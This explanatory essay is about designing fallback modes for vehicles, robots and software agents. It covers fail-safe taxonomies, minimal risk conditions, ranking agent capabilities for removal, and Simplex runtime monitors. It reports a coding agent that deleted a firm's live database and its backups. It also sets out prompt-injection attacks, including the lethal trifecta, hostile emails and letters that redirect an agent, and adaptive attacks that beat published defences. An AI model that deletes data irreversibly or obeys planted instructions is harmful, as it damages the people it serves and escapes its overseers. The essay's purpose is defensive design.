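# Designing fallback modes that keep an AI system useful while removing its capacity to cause harm

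## What a fallback mode is and what it has to achieve

A fallback mode is a reduced way of operating that a system enters when there is no longer good reason to trust its normal operation. The idea is older than artificial intelligence. Many combustion engines have a "limp home" mode, which lets a driver finish the journey at lower speed after a fault. In an ordinary car, the driver is the last resort. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, point out that a highly automated vehicle has no driver to fall back on, so the last resort has to be part of the design.

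The engineering association SAE sets out the levels of driving automation in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), commonly known as J3016. One of its examples is a car that drives itself while a person in the driver's seat stays ready to take over. One of the car's radar sensors fails, and it can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The car asks the person to take over and meanwhile keeps driving, more slowly, for several seconds.

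A hypothetical robot arm is passing parts to a worker across a bench when its camera view goes dark, and its controller can no longer locate the worker. The arm could freeze, move slowly, or back away to its own side, but if it is holding something heavy, none of these is obviously right.

A software agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by operating other software, can run into the same problem. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving customer records between two databases when the service that checks its permissions stops responding. It can continue with the last permissions it had, stop and leave the transfer unfinished, or limit itself to reading. In all of these cases, most of the machinery still works, but there is no longer good reason to rely on it, and doing nothing also has consequences.

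### Stopping, carrying on, and carrying on with less

Engineers have names for the main responses to a fault. A fail-safe system stops doing its job and settles into a safe condition. A fail-operational system keeps its full function, usually because it has a spare for whatever broke. In graceful degradation, the system keeps part of its function, or all of it at a lower standard. A degraded mode is a fallback mode in which the system still does part of its job.

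Stolte and colleagues make these distinctions exact. They define a safe state as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk", which presupposes a threshold up to which society accepts risk. For a given combination of faults, f, the system's operability, o(f), is 1 if the system holds a safe state while still providing its function, 0 if it holds a safe state without providing its function, and −1 if it does not hold a safe state. A second quantity compares the performance still available, p_a, with the nominal performance, p_nom, that engineers expect of a fault-free system.

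| Response to the faults f | o(f) | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | 1 | p_a ≥ p_nom |
| Fail-degraded (graceful degradation) | 1 | p_a < p_nom |
| Fail-safe | 0 | function stops |
| Fail-unsafe | −1 | no safe state |

Stopping works only where a safe state exists and the system can reach it in time. The computer scientist Kopetz, in a definition that Stolte and colleagues discuss, adds that the safe state belongs to the thing under control and not to the computer controlling it. For example, switching off the autopilot of an aircraft at cruising height does not land it. This is easier to miss with software, where an agent's process can shut down cleanly and still leave records half-moved, with an incomplete set in each of two databases.

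A system needs enough redundancy to keep full function after a fault. Stolte and colleagues describe a steering system with no mechanical link to the wheel, in which two motors, A and B, turn the steering rack. After a certain fault, motor A goes slack and applies no torque. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the car needs 10 units of torque for full steering. If motor B can supply all 10, the steering is fail-operational for that fault. If B can supply only 6, the steering is fail-degraded, provided that 6 is enough to drive safely. Motor A fails safe in both cases, but how well the car steers afterward depends on how much of the load motor B can take over.

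These labels describe how a system responds to particular faults. Steering that still works after one motor fails may be fail-unsafe if both fail. To label a whole system, an engineer would have to know every possible combination of faults, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least". A buyer therefore learns little from a manufacturer's claim that a product is "fail-operational" unless the manufacturer also names the faults.

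A system can degrade gracefully when its job can be divided into parts or done more slowly, and when the reduced service is safe in its surroundings. A car that drops to 30 km/h is a minor nuisance on a side street but a hazard on a motorway. Anything that depends on the system must also cope with the reduced service.

Not all writers use the terms as they appear in the table. In their survey of the literature, Stolte and colleagues found some who count reduced operation as fail-operational, and one pair who reserve "fail-safe" for a system "designed not to fail", which is close to the opposite of the usual meaning. The taxonomy is also limited to faults and rests on the assumption that the designers specified the system properly, but many reasons for falling back are not faults. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, collected nearly thirty reasons for an automated car to break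 off its journey, including fog banks, flash ice, other drivers breaking traffic rules, and passengers misbehaving.

### The minimal risk condition

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which vehicle engineers designed a driving system, including the roads, weather, speeds and times of day. In J3016, the two occasions for fallback are leaving the ODD and a failure that stops the system from driving reliably.

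In either event the car may end up in a minimal risk condition (MRC). SAE defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle, after performing the fallback, to "reduce the risk of a crash" when the trip "cannot or should not be continued". The car gets there by a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM), which ISO's *Intelligent transport systems — Minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) for automated driving* (2024) describes as the system's automated fallback response. The end state can vary widely. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives the examples of a car on a motorway that pulls on to the hard shoulder because of a minor sensor fault, and a slow city shuttle that stops where it is because its forward lidar (a laser range sensor) is damaged.

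At SAE Level 3, a person on standby handles the fallback, while at Level 4 the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition (MRC) without help. J3016 treats ordinary driving and fallback as separate functions, and a car can drive very well for years without having an adequate fallback.

The separation can leave a car without a working fallback. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a construction site. The site lies outside the car's ODD, so the car calls a remote operator, who starts guiding it through. If the radio link then degrades, the operator can no longer control the car, and the automated system wasn't designed to handle the site, so neither can carry out a proper manoeuvre. The paper proposes that the car should go, with or without remote help, only where it can still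 reach an adequate MRC by itself. It seems right, well beyond cars, to limit normal operation to conditions in which a fallback is always available.

### Why the least risky state may not be safe

A state has minimal risk if no other reachable state has less, and it is safe if its risk falls below the accepted threshold. The least risky reachable state may still be unsafe, so it is better to keep the two terms separate. Kröger and Brettin similarly describe the minimal risk condition (MRC) as the least risky state in the current situation. Standards differ on this point. Stolte and colleagues report that a draft of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without any fault, equated the MRC with the safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguished them.

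Some made-up numbers show how the minimal risk option can still exceed the accepted risk. Suppose the accepted risk of injury is 1 in 100,000 per event, and a car has lost its forward sensors. Driving on to the next exit carries a risk of 40 in 100,000, and stopping in the lane carries 15. Stopping on the shoulder would carry only 0.5, but the car can't choose it because, without sensors, it can't establish that the way across is clear. Stopping in the lane is therefore the minimal risk option, although its risk is 15 times the accepted level.

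The manoeuvre needs as much scrutiny as the state it ends in. Brettin and colleagues call something a "minimal risk manoeuvre" only if the vehicle analyses its surroundings while doing it. Ending in a minimal risk condition is not enough, because any manoeuvre may do that. In earlier work, several of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that the strategy could be considered unsafe under their assumptions.

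It is hard to assign blame for a poor stopping place if the minimal risk condition (MRC) is whatever the system can manage at the time, because a badly designed system then has an easier target than a good one. A blog post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society proposes splitting the term in two. The attainable MRC is the state the car can actually reach, given the limits of its driving system, the rest of the vehicle and the road. The expected MRC is the state it ought to reach given only the limits of the rest of the vehicle and the road. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two are the same, because no driver, human or automated, could get to the shoulder. They differ if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors. The car can then only stop in its lane, but it would have reached the shoulder with an intact driving system, so the driving system has failed.

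Without the split, the post argues, the definition of Level 4 is circular. A Level 4 system is one that can reach an MRC unaided. If the MRC is whatever state the system can reach, then any car that reliably stops somewhere qualifies, and Level 3 disappears as a separate category. The post concedes that the proposal needs a line between the driving system and the rest of the vehicle, and that this line is hard to draw. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either. But the principle holds even without a precise line. In the numerical example, the attainable risk is 15 and the expected risk is one half, and nearly all of the difference comes from the design. The same is true of the software agent that halts with half the records moved because nobody gave it a way to undo its work. Halting may have been the best option it had, but that doesn't justify a design that left it no better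 one.

### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

Official definitions of the minimal risk condition have been getting weaker. In January 2020, BSI defined it as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June, BSI had changed the wording to "reduce the risk". GlobalAutoRegs' *FRAV status report* (2020), from a website that tracks vehicle regulation, similarly notes that a United Nations expert group chose "minimal" over "minimum" because the manoeuvre depends on road conditions and the best solution available.

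The UN's new rules for automated vehicles use the term "mitigated risk condition". The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) dates their adoption to 24 June 2026. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation stands unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that the drafters were still revising the wording in May, when they replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Readers can easily miss the change in terms because MRC can stand for either "minimal risk condition" or "mitigated risk condition".

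Whatever the drafters' reason for the change, "mitigated" is less likely than "minimal" to be mistaken for "safe", though neither word means that. "Minimal" implies that somebody has compared the alternatives and found none better, while "mitigated" implies only that the risk is lower than it would otherwise have been. GlobalAutoRegs' proposed *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists stopping in the lane as a possible end state, alongside the shoulder and the nearest parking spot. The drawback of the weaker term is that a fallback can count as successful even when it leaves the car somewhere unsafe. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on the reporting duties in the new rules, gives as its rationale that they require no report when a car achieves its mitigated risk condition in an unsafe place.

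### The design problem

The designer of any fallback mode, for a vehicle or any other system, has to remove as much of the system's capacity for harm as possible, keep as much of its service as possible, and at the same time account for the harm the fallback itself causes. Residual capability is what the system can still do in fallback, whether useful or harmful. The trigger is the signal and threshold that put the system into fallback. In its guide Flex 1888, BSI sets a useful precedent for the third task by treating the trigger, manoeuvre and final condition as one event and aiming to minimise the risk of the whole event.

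The definition of harm depends on the field. In ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics, harm means injury or damage to health, and excludes damage to property or reputation. Software agents need a wider definition, because this one would leave out nearly everything they can do wrong, such as deleting files, leaking data or paying the wrong person.

The records agent shows how the parts of the problem interact. The figures below are illustrative counts of harmful events per 1,000 failures of the permission service.

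| Mode | Harm from residual capability | Harm from switching | Total | Work kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with old permissions | 9 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| Read only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Halt | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0% |

Halting does more harm than the read-only mode and less work, because it strands half-finished jobs. A designer who considered only capacity for harm would still choose it, since it removes all of that capacity. If stranded jobs were nearly harmless, so that switching to a halt caused 0.5 harmful events instead of 4, halting would do the least harm of the three. The designer would then have to decide whether keeping half the agent's work is worth 1.5 extra harmful events, which a taxonomy can't settle.

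Switching to fallback also causes harm when nothing was wrong. Such a switch, called a nuisance activation, brings no safety benefit. A person can prevent some of this harm by helping the system continue. In remote assistance, a distant human advises or authorises the system without continuously controlling it. This depends far less on the connection than remote driving, in which the human steers and brakes in real time. A calculation for one machine can also be misleading when applied to many, because a single shared event, such as a network failure, can send many systems into fallback at once. This is called a common-cause fallback. Traffic can get round one car stopped in its lane, but several hundred cars stopped in the same minute can block the roads that recovery crews need.

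## Choosing which capabilities to remove first

The records agent in the last section had only three modes. Most systems can do many separate things, and a designer can take away any combination of them. In one method, the designer lists every capability and estimates how severe the harm from misusing it would be, whether anyone could reverse that harm, how fast it would happen, how much the capability depends on the part that failed, and how much usefulness the system would lose without it. The designer then removes capabilities in order, starting with those whose removal avoids the most harm per unit of usefulness lost.

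Everything except usefulness goes into one figure for expected harm, h:

h = p × s × (1 − u)

Here p is the chance that the capability goes wrong during the fallback, s is the severity if it does, and u is the share of the harm that people can undo in time. A capability that depends on the failed part has a higher p. Harm that happens quickly lowers u because people have less time to step in.

This example uses a hypothetical office agent that answers customers' letters and maintains their records. The harm and usefulness figures are illustrative, and each set adds up to 100.

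| Capability | Harm | Usefulness | Harm avoided per unit of usefulness | Running total: harm avoided | Running total: usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete records | 40 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Issue refunds | 25 | 10 | 2.5 | 65 | 12 |
| Send outside email | 20 | 15 | 1.3 | 85 | 27 |
| Edit records | 10 | 13 | 0.8 | 95 | 40 |
| Draft replies | 3 | 30 | 0.1 | 98 | 70 |
| Read records | 2 | 30 | 0.07 | 100 | 100 |

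Removing the first three capabilities reduces harm by 85 and usefulness by 27. The agent can still look up a customer, correct an address and draft a reply, but a member of staff sends the reply and pays any refund.

Deleting and editing can score very differently even if they go wrong equally often and equally badly. Suppose p is 0.5 and s is 100 for both. If staff can undo 80% of the harm from bad edits but only 20% of the harm from bad deletions, h is 10 for editing and 40 for deleting.

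A rough estimate is enough to rank deletion above refunds, because the harm figure for deletion would have to be eight times too high before refunds overtook it. Ranking refunds above outside email takes more care, because overestimating the harm from refunds by a factor of less than two would be enough to reverse the order.

The ranking can also miss the lowest-cost combination, because each capability must be either removed whole or kept. A designer who needs to avoid only 75 units of harm and follows the ranking would remove deletion, refunds and email, at a cost of 27. Removing deletion, refunds and editing avoids exactly 75 and costs 25. Six capabilities allow only 64 combinations, so a designer can easily check them all.

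### Estimating harm and usefulness

It is easy to overestimate how reversible an action is. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort the actions of software agents into five classes. Actions in the first class have no effect. Those in the second are restorable, but only if someone saved the full earlier state, the agent has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Those in the third are compensable, meaning that a further step can bring about an acceptable equivalent at a known cost. Those in the fourth are hard to recover from without a person or an outside process. Those in the fifth are irreversible, and they include anything the agent discloses to outsiders.

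Waghmare and Sufi used this scheme, with AI help, to class 21.5% of 536 tools as irreversible and 62.1% as having no effect. Sufi then reviewed 148 of the ratings, again with AI help, and agreed with only 75, judging 67 of the other tools harder to undo than first rated and six easier. A review by one of the paper's authors is weak evidence about any particular tool, but nearly all the disagreements were in the same direction, so it seems wise to mark u down when in doubt.

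Other designs are similarly cautious. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) give a borderline tool the riskier label. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents. The system rates each tool by its least reversible effect and will not start if a tool's declaration overstates how reversible its effects are.

The value of u can also change from one minute to the next. *POLAR* (2026) bases its scores on the current state of the system, and an undo that is available only under a certain condition scores zero once that condition no longer holds. For example, an agent might be able to cancel an order only until the warehouse ships it.

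The speed of harm matters because undoing it may depend on somebody noticing in time. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single call also wiped the backups and led to a 30-hour outage. The backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and the cloud provider's interface did not ask for confirmation, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* points out that some details come from the chatbot's own account. The company eventually got its data back. The agent could destroy the backups along with the live data, faster than a person could have intervened,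 yet anyone scoring deletion the day before might have set u high because of those backups.

Many designers will start with a coarser method than these formulas. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends rating each tool low, medium or high according to whether it can write as well as read, how reversible its effects are, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. These ratings are enough for a first pass, but the formulas need numbers. Iyer and Babu assign 0 to reading, 1 to reversible changes, and 4 to actions that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or able to move money, so one action at the top level counts for more than two reversible ones.

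A capability's usefulness is hard to measure, and frequency of use is a poor substitute. An agent might make fifty tool calls to prepare one email to a customer, and all fifty would be wasted if it couldn't send the email. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. This suggests that an agent without irreversible actions could still make nearly all of its usual calls, but it might be much less useful. The 0.8% figure is also an estimate by Anthropic's model Claude, which judged each call in isolation.

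Iyer and Babu measured completed tasks instead. They built a simulated office with 100 tools and hid each risky tool until the task needed it and a trusted step, such as a confirmation from the user, had authorised it. They also planted prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in text the agent will read, and used a test agent that obeyed them whenever it could. All of the attacks succeeded when every tool was visible, but hiding the risky tools stopped them all, and the agent still completed every ordinary task. A less suitable setting of the same method blocked half of the tasks that needed a risky tool. Iyer and Babu wrote both the tasks and the attacks, so the perfect scores may not carry over to a real office. Still, the result suggests that removing a capability makes an agent much less limited if it can have the capability back for the one step that needs it.

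### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

The ranking adds up harms one capability at a time, which fails when the harm comes from a combination of capabilities. The programmer Simon Willison named the best-known example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Language models can't reliably tell their user's instructions from instructions in a document, so an attacker who emails an assistant and tells it to forward the user's password-reset messages to an outside address has some chance of success.

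The theft requires all three capabilities. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot instruct the agent, and without an outside channel the data cannot leave. Each capability may look harmless when reviewed separately. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) counted 1,360 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting the two. It found 121 servers with tools that take in outside content, 149 with tools that read private data and 89 with tools that reach the network. These are small minorities, but Willison worries that the protocol encourages users to mix tools from different sources.

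The office agent has all three parts of the trifecta. Customers' letters are untrusted content, their records are private data, and email can send that data out. Suppose that 15 of the 20 units of harm in the email row come from data theft. The designer could just as reasonably have put those 15 units in the row for reading records, since theft needs that too. Reading would then score 17/30, or about 0.6, and email 5/15, or about 0.3. A designer following the ranking would remove reading, losing 30 units of usefulness, before removing email, which would lose only 15, purely because of which row the theft was counted in.

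It is better to give the combination its own row. Its harm is 15. Removing any one of its capabilities prevents the theft, so the usefulness lost is only that of the least useful one. The loss is 15 for outside email, 30 for reading records, and 30 for reading letters, which the agent must do to draft replies. The fallback mode should therefore remove outside email, which also eliminates the other 5 units of harm from email.

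Software companies have mostly reached the same conclusion. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found this weakness, and writes that the companies usually fixed it by blocking the route by which data could leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a reduced mode that takes this approach. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February and extended it to personal accounts in June. People choose the setting themselves, but it poses the same design problem as an automatic fallback. The mode limits browsing to cached pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network, and turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads. People can still upload files and generate images.

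OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page warns that a hostile instruction in a cached page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and spoil an answer. Data may also escape through connected apps, which an organisation's administrators control separately. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid any write action whose effects an attacker might see. This test is useful for outside communication in general, because an agent that can edit a public web page can leak a customer's address without using email.

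Removing the capability that the system can most easily do without may come too late to prevent harm. If the office agent has already read a hostile letter when the fallback begins, blocking further letters doesn't remove the instruction it has read. Closing the outside channel can still prevent a leak, provided that the data hasn't already been sent.

Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that requires approval for every tool that could send data out once an agent has read any data in a session. They replayed recorded agent runs containing 29 harmful actions that they could trace to an attack. A simpler rule, which required approval for writing but not reading, stopped 18 of them. The history-based rule stopped all 29 and added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. It caught the other 11 because it treated fetching a web page as a way to send data out. The address an agent requests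 can carry stolen data to the site's owner, even though fetching a page looks like reading.

Detecting hostile instructions has a poor record as an alternative to removing capabilities. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their attacks as they went. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the 12 had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

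#### The Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. A hijacked agent can also delete files or pay the wrong person, and Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea to such cases. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, it states, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs (A)
- it can reach sensitive systems or private data (B)
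- it can change state or communicate externally (C)

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Meta drew partly on the trifecta and partly on a 2019 guideline for the Chromium browser. The guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*, allows programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

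Meta's example is an email assistant that a spam message could trick into forwarding the user's inbox. The developer can let it read mail only from trusted senders, deny it access to real private data, or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each option removes or limits one property the attack depends on, and each leaves the assistant able to do different things.

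Removing deletion, refunds and outside email breaks the trifecta, but the office agent still violates the rule because it reads customers' letters (A), reads their records (B) and edits those records (C). A hostile letter could contain an instruction to replace the bank details on another customer's record, and the next refund that staff paid would go to the attacker. Editing's harm score of 10 covered only honest mistakes. To satisfy the rule, the designer can have staff approve each edit or remove editing as well, which brings the totals removed to 95 points of harm and 40 of usefulness. Stopping the agent from reading letters would break both combinations, but it would remove 30 points of usefulness, compared with 28 for removing email and editing together.

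An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm. Willison, posting as simonw (2025) in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as safe, even though it can do harm without any private data. An agent that browses the open web and fills in forms could post abuse or place false orders. Meta also concedes that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Many fallbacks are triggered by such mistakes, so the rule can serve as a check after the ranking but can't replace it.

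Designers can narrow some capabilities instead of removing them. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends extracting only specific, structured fields from outside text. One program could read each letter and give the agent only an order number and a complaint type from a fixed list, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. OpenAI says this greatly reduces the risk but doesn't fully remove it. However, an agent that sees only "late delivery" will write a worse reply than one that has read the letter.

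### Capabilities that the fallback has to keep

Some capabilities can do harm but also bring the system to its safe state or hold it there. A car's brakes can cause a rear-end collision, but the car needs them to stop. The simple ranking is especially likely to place such capabilities too early in the removal order, because people seldom use many of them in normal operation and removing them seems to sacrifice little usefulness.

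Suppose the office agent's software has a restore function that replaces damaged records with saved copies. Its usefulness on an ordinary day is 1, and its harm is 5 because it overwrites records. Its harm-to-usefulness ratio of 5 would make it the second capability to remove, ahead of refunds. But staff need this function to undo 80% of the harm from bad edits. If they lose it and have no other remedy, u falls from 0.8 to 0 and the harm from editing rises from 10 to 50, so removing the function avoids 5 units of harm but adds 40.

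Designers can exclude the capabilities a system needs to operate safely before ranking the rest for removal. For a car, these include brakes, steering and lights. A robot may need to keep its grip on a load. A software agent needs its logs, a way to undo its work and a way to contact a human.

Removing a shared component can easily disable logging by accident. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group agreed to amend draft rules for automated vehicles to require camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. A camera that is too unreliable for steering may still provide evidence of what happened, so the fallback should stop using it for driving but leave it on.

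Removing a capability can also cut off the agent's contact with a human. OpenAI's guide to building agents says a failing agent should be able to halt and hand control back to its user. If the office agent alerts a human by email, removing "send email" as a single capability would stop those alerts. The designer should split the capability in two, blocking messages to outside addresses but allowing messages to one fixed internal address. The agent must not be able to change that address, or a hostile letter could get it to send messages outside.

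A system can keep a capability without giving the agent control over it. PocketOS had backups, but its agent could delete them. *Parallax* (2026) proposes that the surrounding system save the state of a file or database before any destructive action. This offers little protection if the agent can also reach the saved copies. The paper acknowledges that restoring a saved copy cannot recall an email.

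Undoing an agent's changes can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let another writer change it, and then restored the version from before the agent's edit. This erased the other writer's work in all eight trials. A second method compared the versions and removed only the agent's change, which preserved the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits had changed the same line, it left the file as it was for a person to resolve. A fallback should therefore keep the second kind of undo, and preferably have someone available to resolve conflicting edits.

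### When the failed part changes the order

A ranking holds only for a particular fault. Suppose the index that matches letters to customers becomes corrupted, and the office agent often opens the wrong person's file. The usefulness of reading records might then fall from 30 to 5 and its harm rise from 2 to 20. Its ratio of harm to usefulness would be 4, which moves it from last place in the table to second. Drafting replies gets worse too, because the drafts would quote from the wrong files. Designers need to prepare a separate table for each important fault in advance, because a malfunctioning system is unlikely to rank its own capabilities well.

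In Iyer and Babu's experiment, risky tools stayed hidden until a trusted step had authorised them. When attackers could forge the authorisation, their success rate rose from zero to 25%, the same as for a method with no authorisation check. Any capability that is safe only because somebody approves its use depends indirectly on the approval record, so a fallback that begins because that record is in doubt should remove all such capabilities together.

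Choosing which capabilities to remove is hardest when the language model itself is in doubt. All six of the office agent's capabilities then depend on the suspect part, including the ones that looked harmless. The best ones to keep are those whose results a person can check before they take effect. Drafting qualifies if staff read each draft, and editing qualifies only if someone approves the change first.

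### Speed, force and irreversible actions

What to remove first differs between cars, robots and software agents because they do harm in different ways.

| System | Remove first | Why | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicle | Speed | Crash energy and braking distance grow with the square of speed | Brakes, steering, lights |
| Robot arm | Speed and force | Even a slow arm can crush | Enough force to hold its load |
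| Software agent | Irreversible actions | One call can do all the damage | Logs, undo, a line to a human |

Slowing down is usually a good first step for a vehicle because its kinetic energy, ½mv², depends on its mass m and the square of its speed v. Halving the speed therefore removes three-quarters of the energy. A 1,500 kg car carries about 579 kilojoules at 100 km/h and about 145 at 50 km/h. Braking distance also increases with the square of speed. At a steady deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h and about 14 metres from 50 km/h.

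Unlike the office agent's capabilities, a car's speed can also be reduced a little at a time. A simple model treats usefulness as proportional to speed and harm as proportional to energy. Slowing from 100 to 90 km/h then removes 10% of the usefulness and 19% of the harm. Slowing from 20 to 10 km/h removes the same amount of usefulness but only 3% of the harm at 100 km/h. Each further reduction therefore prevents less harm for the same loss of usefulness. The assumption about harm fails on a motorway, where driving slowly is itself a hazard.

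The same formula applies to a moving robot arm, so slowing it helps, within limits that depend on the robot and the people near it. But a motor can push just as hard at low speed, and an arm that pins someone against a bench can injure them while hardly moving, so the designer has to limit force separately, without letting the arm drop what it is holding.

Slowing a software agent does much less, because a single deletion does the same damage at one call per minute as at a hundred. Slowing helps mainly where harm builds up from many small actions. For instance, a cap of five refunds an hour at £50 each limits the loss to £250 an hour and gives staff time to notice. Deletions and disclosures can't be partly limited in this way, so the agent has to lose the ability to make them or wait for a person's approval each time.

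## Deciding when to switch, and how far

Once a designer knows which capabilities to remove, they must decide what should trigger the switch. If the system switches too late, the fallback may no longer prevent the harm, but if it switches too readily, users will repeatedly lose those capabilities when nothing is wrong.

### The Simplex architecture

Much of the engineering work on timing builds on the Simplex architecture, a pattern for control systems that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues described in the late 1990s. Sha introduces the idea with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a much faster one. They can still use the fast one if they let it rearrange the items but not add, delete or change any. A small verified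 checker then confirms that the output is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program misses its deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

A sorted list is easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex therefore checks something weaker, which is whether a simple controller could still rescue the system after the command:

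1. A capable but unverified controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state to which the command would lead.
3. If a simple, verified controller could recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through.
4. If it could not, the monitor rejects the command and gives control to the simple controller.
5. When the system is safely back within its limits, the monitor may return control to the capable controller.

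*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety, not do the same job as the capable one. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range where the second one could keep it stable. The untrusted component can also be a person, as in Sha's example of a pump that lets a patient take morphine after surgery. The pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button.

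### Why the switch comes before the limit

A system can be within its safety limits and already be certain to break them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety constraint, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system admissible from then on. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 5 metres from a wall, is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car needs about 14 metres to stop. A monitor that waited for a violation would hand over control too late for the simple controller to prevent it.

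The monitor also needs a margin for the delay between checks. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by the state's maximum rate of change times the time between checks. If the monitor checks ten times a second, a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres between checks, so it must start braking about 15 metres from the wall instead of 14. A real margin would also cover slow brakes and errors in the measured distance.

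A software agent can switch to a fallback mode no later than the last moment before an action that nobody can undo. A monitor that checks permanent deletions only after the agent has made them is too late, however quickly it works.

Aviation engineers call the general approach runtime assurance, because it limits what an unproven component can do while it runs instead of proving beforehand that the component works. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, applies it mainly to drones. The standard distinguishes the "predefined bounds", which are the limits of safe operation, from the monitor's trigger threshold, which designers derive from those bounds. Crossing the predefined bounds counts as a failure of the whole runtime assurance system.

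The right threshold for switching depends on how good the fallback is. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, write that designers must consider whether the recovery function can still bring the aircraft back. They would let an aircraft operate only where it has an adequate fallback, as Brettin and colleagues would with cars, but they also require a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there. If either is missing, designers have to build it or forbid operation in those conditions.

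### A delivery robot with a learned controller

How early to switch also depends on how well the monitor's model matches the machine. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its planned path, as a delivery robot on a pavement might. They used a mathematical model of the robot to calculate the positions and headings from which its simple controller, a path-following rule, would bring it back safely. Twenty times a second, the monitor predicted where the main controller's command would take the robot, and switched to the simple controller if the prediction fell outside that recoverable region.

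They first ran 4,000 simulations with the model used for the calculation, reversing the main controller's steering for three seconds in each. Looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. They then injected faults into the real robot, using three versions of the fallback on paths of three curvatures.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Largest deviation | Settings in which the robot broke the 1 m limit |
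|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.25 s | 2.31 m | 9 of 9 |
| 0.5 s | 1.11 m | 2 of 9 |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m | 0 of 9 |

The guarantee held for the model but not for the robot, because the model left out physical effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. The researchers had to find a safe look-ahead by trial and error.

In the last test, the main controller was a neural network that had learned to imitate a human driver, and the monitor looked 0.6 seconds ahead. Over three runs on an urban track, the simple controller took control three times, each for about a second at most, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. These figures exclude switches at the start and end of the route, which Jäger and colleagues attribute to discontinuities there. Three runs are far too few to establish how often the network would fail, but they suggest that a monitor can leave a learned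 controller in charge nearly all the time.

The drawback of a longer look-ahead is that the monitor will sometimes take control when the main controller would have corrected itself. Measuring how sharply the path curved involved the same trade-off, because averaging over many points could hide a sharp bend, while averaging over few made the monitor react to noise.

### How likely a fault has to be

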